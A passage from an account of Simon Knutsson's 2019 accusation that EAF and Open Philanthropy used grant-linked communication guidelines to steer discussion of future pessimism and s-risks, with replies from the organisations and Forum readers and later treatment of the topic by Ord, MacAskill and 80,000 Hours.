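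At $500,000 a year, the grant was equal to about half of EAF's budget for 2020.

EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

### Knutsson's accusation

Knutsson asked FRI to remove him from its website on 29 July. That October he published a long essay accusing people in effective altruism of using money and connections to steer what others said about ethics and the future. He quoted a message in which Torges wrote that EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, Torges expected more widely read authors to take the group's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

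Several of Knutsson's examples concern attempts to influence particular texts. A week after sending Knutsson the guidelines, Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of "The World Destruction Argument", which a journal had recently accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the subject. Vollmer told Knutsson that he might have discouraged somebody from posting about the paper's argument on the EA Forum if the post had used the phrase "world destruction". Torges also contacted Roger Crisp, who was giving the seminar "Pessimism about the Future". Knutsson did not know what Torges had said to Crisp, and accepted that a warning about violent extremists would have been fine.

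Other parts of the accusation rest on private conversations. Knutsson says that someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. After talking to a manager at EAF, he gathered that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written them, and that Beckstead had been involved in the passages about pessimism. EAF confirms that it worked with Beckstead on the guidelines, but his part in those passages remains Knutsson's inference. Vollmer and colleagues credit Beckstead with a footnote of examples about violence, in which robbing a bank at gunpoint for a good cause is unacceptable, while stealing a laptop is wrong but outside the rule.

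Knutsson suspected that Beckstead and his colleagues exaggerated their fear of violence to suppress a rival moral view. He pointed out that they had themselves promoted classical utilitarianism, which can also imply that one should kill everyone. But Beckstead did advise his own side to discourage extremism, and warned that talk of cosmic stakes can make naive consequentialists dangerous. The group had also feared violence long before the grant. Vollmer and colleagues worried about becoming "a despised group", a phrase from Tomasik's essay on future suffering, which they linked to.

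Knutsson's central complaint does not depend on any secret condition. Open Philanthropy wanted EAF to communicate differently and said openly that this kind of change was a reason for the grant. EAF asked others, including a university researcher, to change how they wrote. One can think this was justified and still agree that a funder was influencing a philosophical debate in which its own grant investigator had taken a side. This influence would have been easier to defend if the organisations had published the guidelines from the start.

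### How people replied

Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on EAF writing the guidelines or avoiding pessimistic claims. According to Knutsson, it replied that it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant. He put similar questions to Torges, who, he says, first wrote that he could not share more and then that EAF was not interested in discussing the matter with him. Beckstead had not replied by late January 2020. Refusing to answer doesn't show that there was a condition, but both organisations had publicly committed to openness and could easily have said there was none if that was true.

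EAF responded indirectly that December. It said some people in its network had been dissatisfied, and that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the full guidelines sooner.

Readers on the EA Forum were mostly unsympathetic to Knutsson. In the discussion *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford, who said he had little allegiance to the people Knutsson criticised, thought it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. He also objected that Knutsson had hardly tried to check his claims and had given the people he accused no chance to respond. Knutsson said he had not contacted them first partly because he feared for his safety. Another commenter, who had never met anyone named in the essay, thought it bad practice to publish confidential messages. Knutsson weakened his case by including minor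 charges about a CV and ghostwriting, one of which he had to correct. But a self-described academic took his side on the syllabus, saying that university teachers normally give a fair account of views they reject.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to evaluate the guidelines at the end of 2020, but said in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* that it had postponed this by a few months. It had also gained another backer, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a new organisation that some CLR staff advised on grants. In the second half of 2020, CLR researchers gave talks at 80,000 Hours, FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and Open Philanthropy.

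### What Oxford wrote afterwards

Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020. He counted both extinction and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes, as Bostrom's original definition allows, but the book is mainly about threats to humanity's survival.

MacAskill went further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which has a chapter on whether the future will be good or bad. He took seriously the possibility that the worst future would be more bad than the best one would be good. He was still optimistic on balance, as most people at Oxford had been all along, mainly because he thought people rarely create bad things for their own sake. The book gave the group's question much more attention than the syllabus Knutsson criticised had, and it was written for the general public.

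In 2022, 80,000 Hours listed s-risks among pressing world problems as a "potential highest priority area", one that might rank among the top problems if people examined it more thoroughly. The listing fits what EAF had hoped to gain from the guidelines, and EAF had by then been advising 80,000 Hours on its material for several years, but neither fact shows that the guidelines led to the listing. 80,000 Hours still gave higher priority to preventing extinction and other existential catastrophes.
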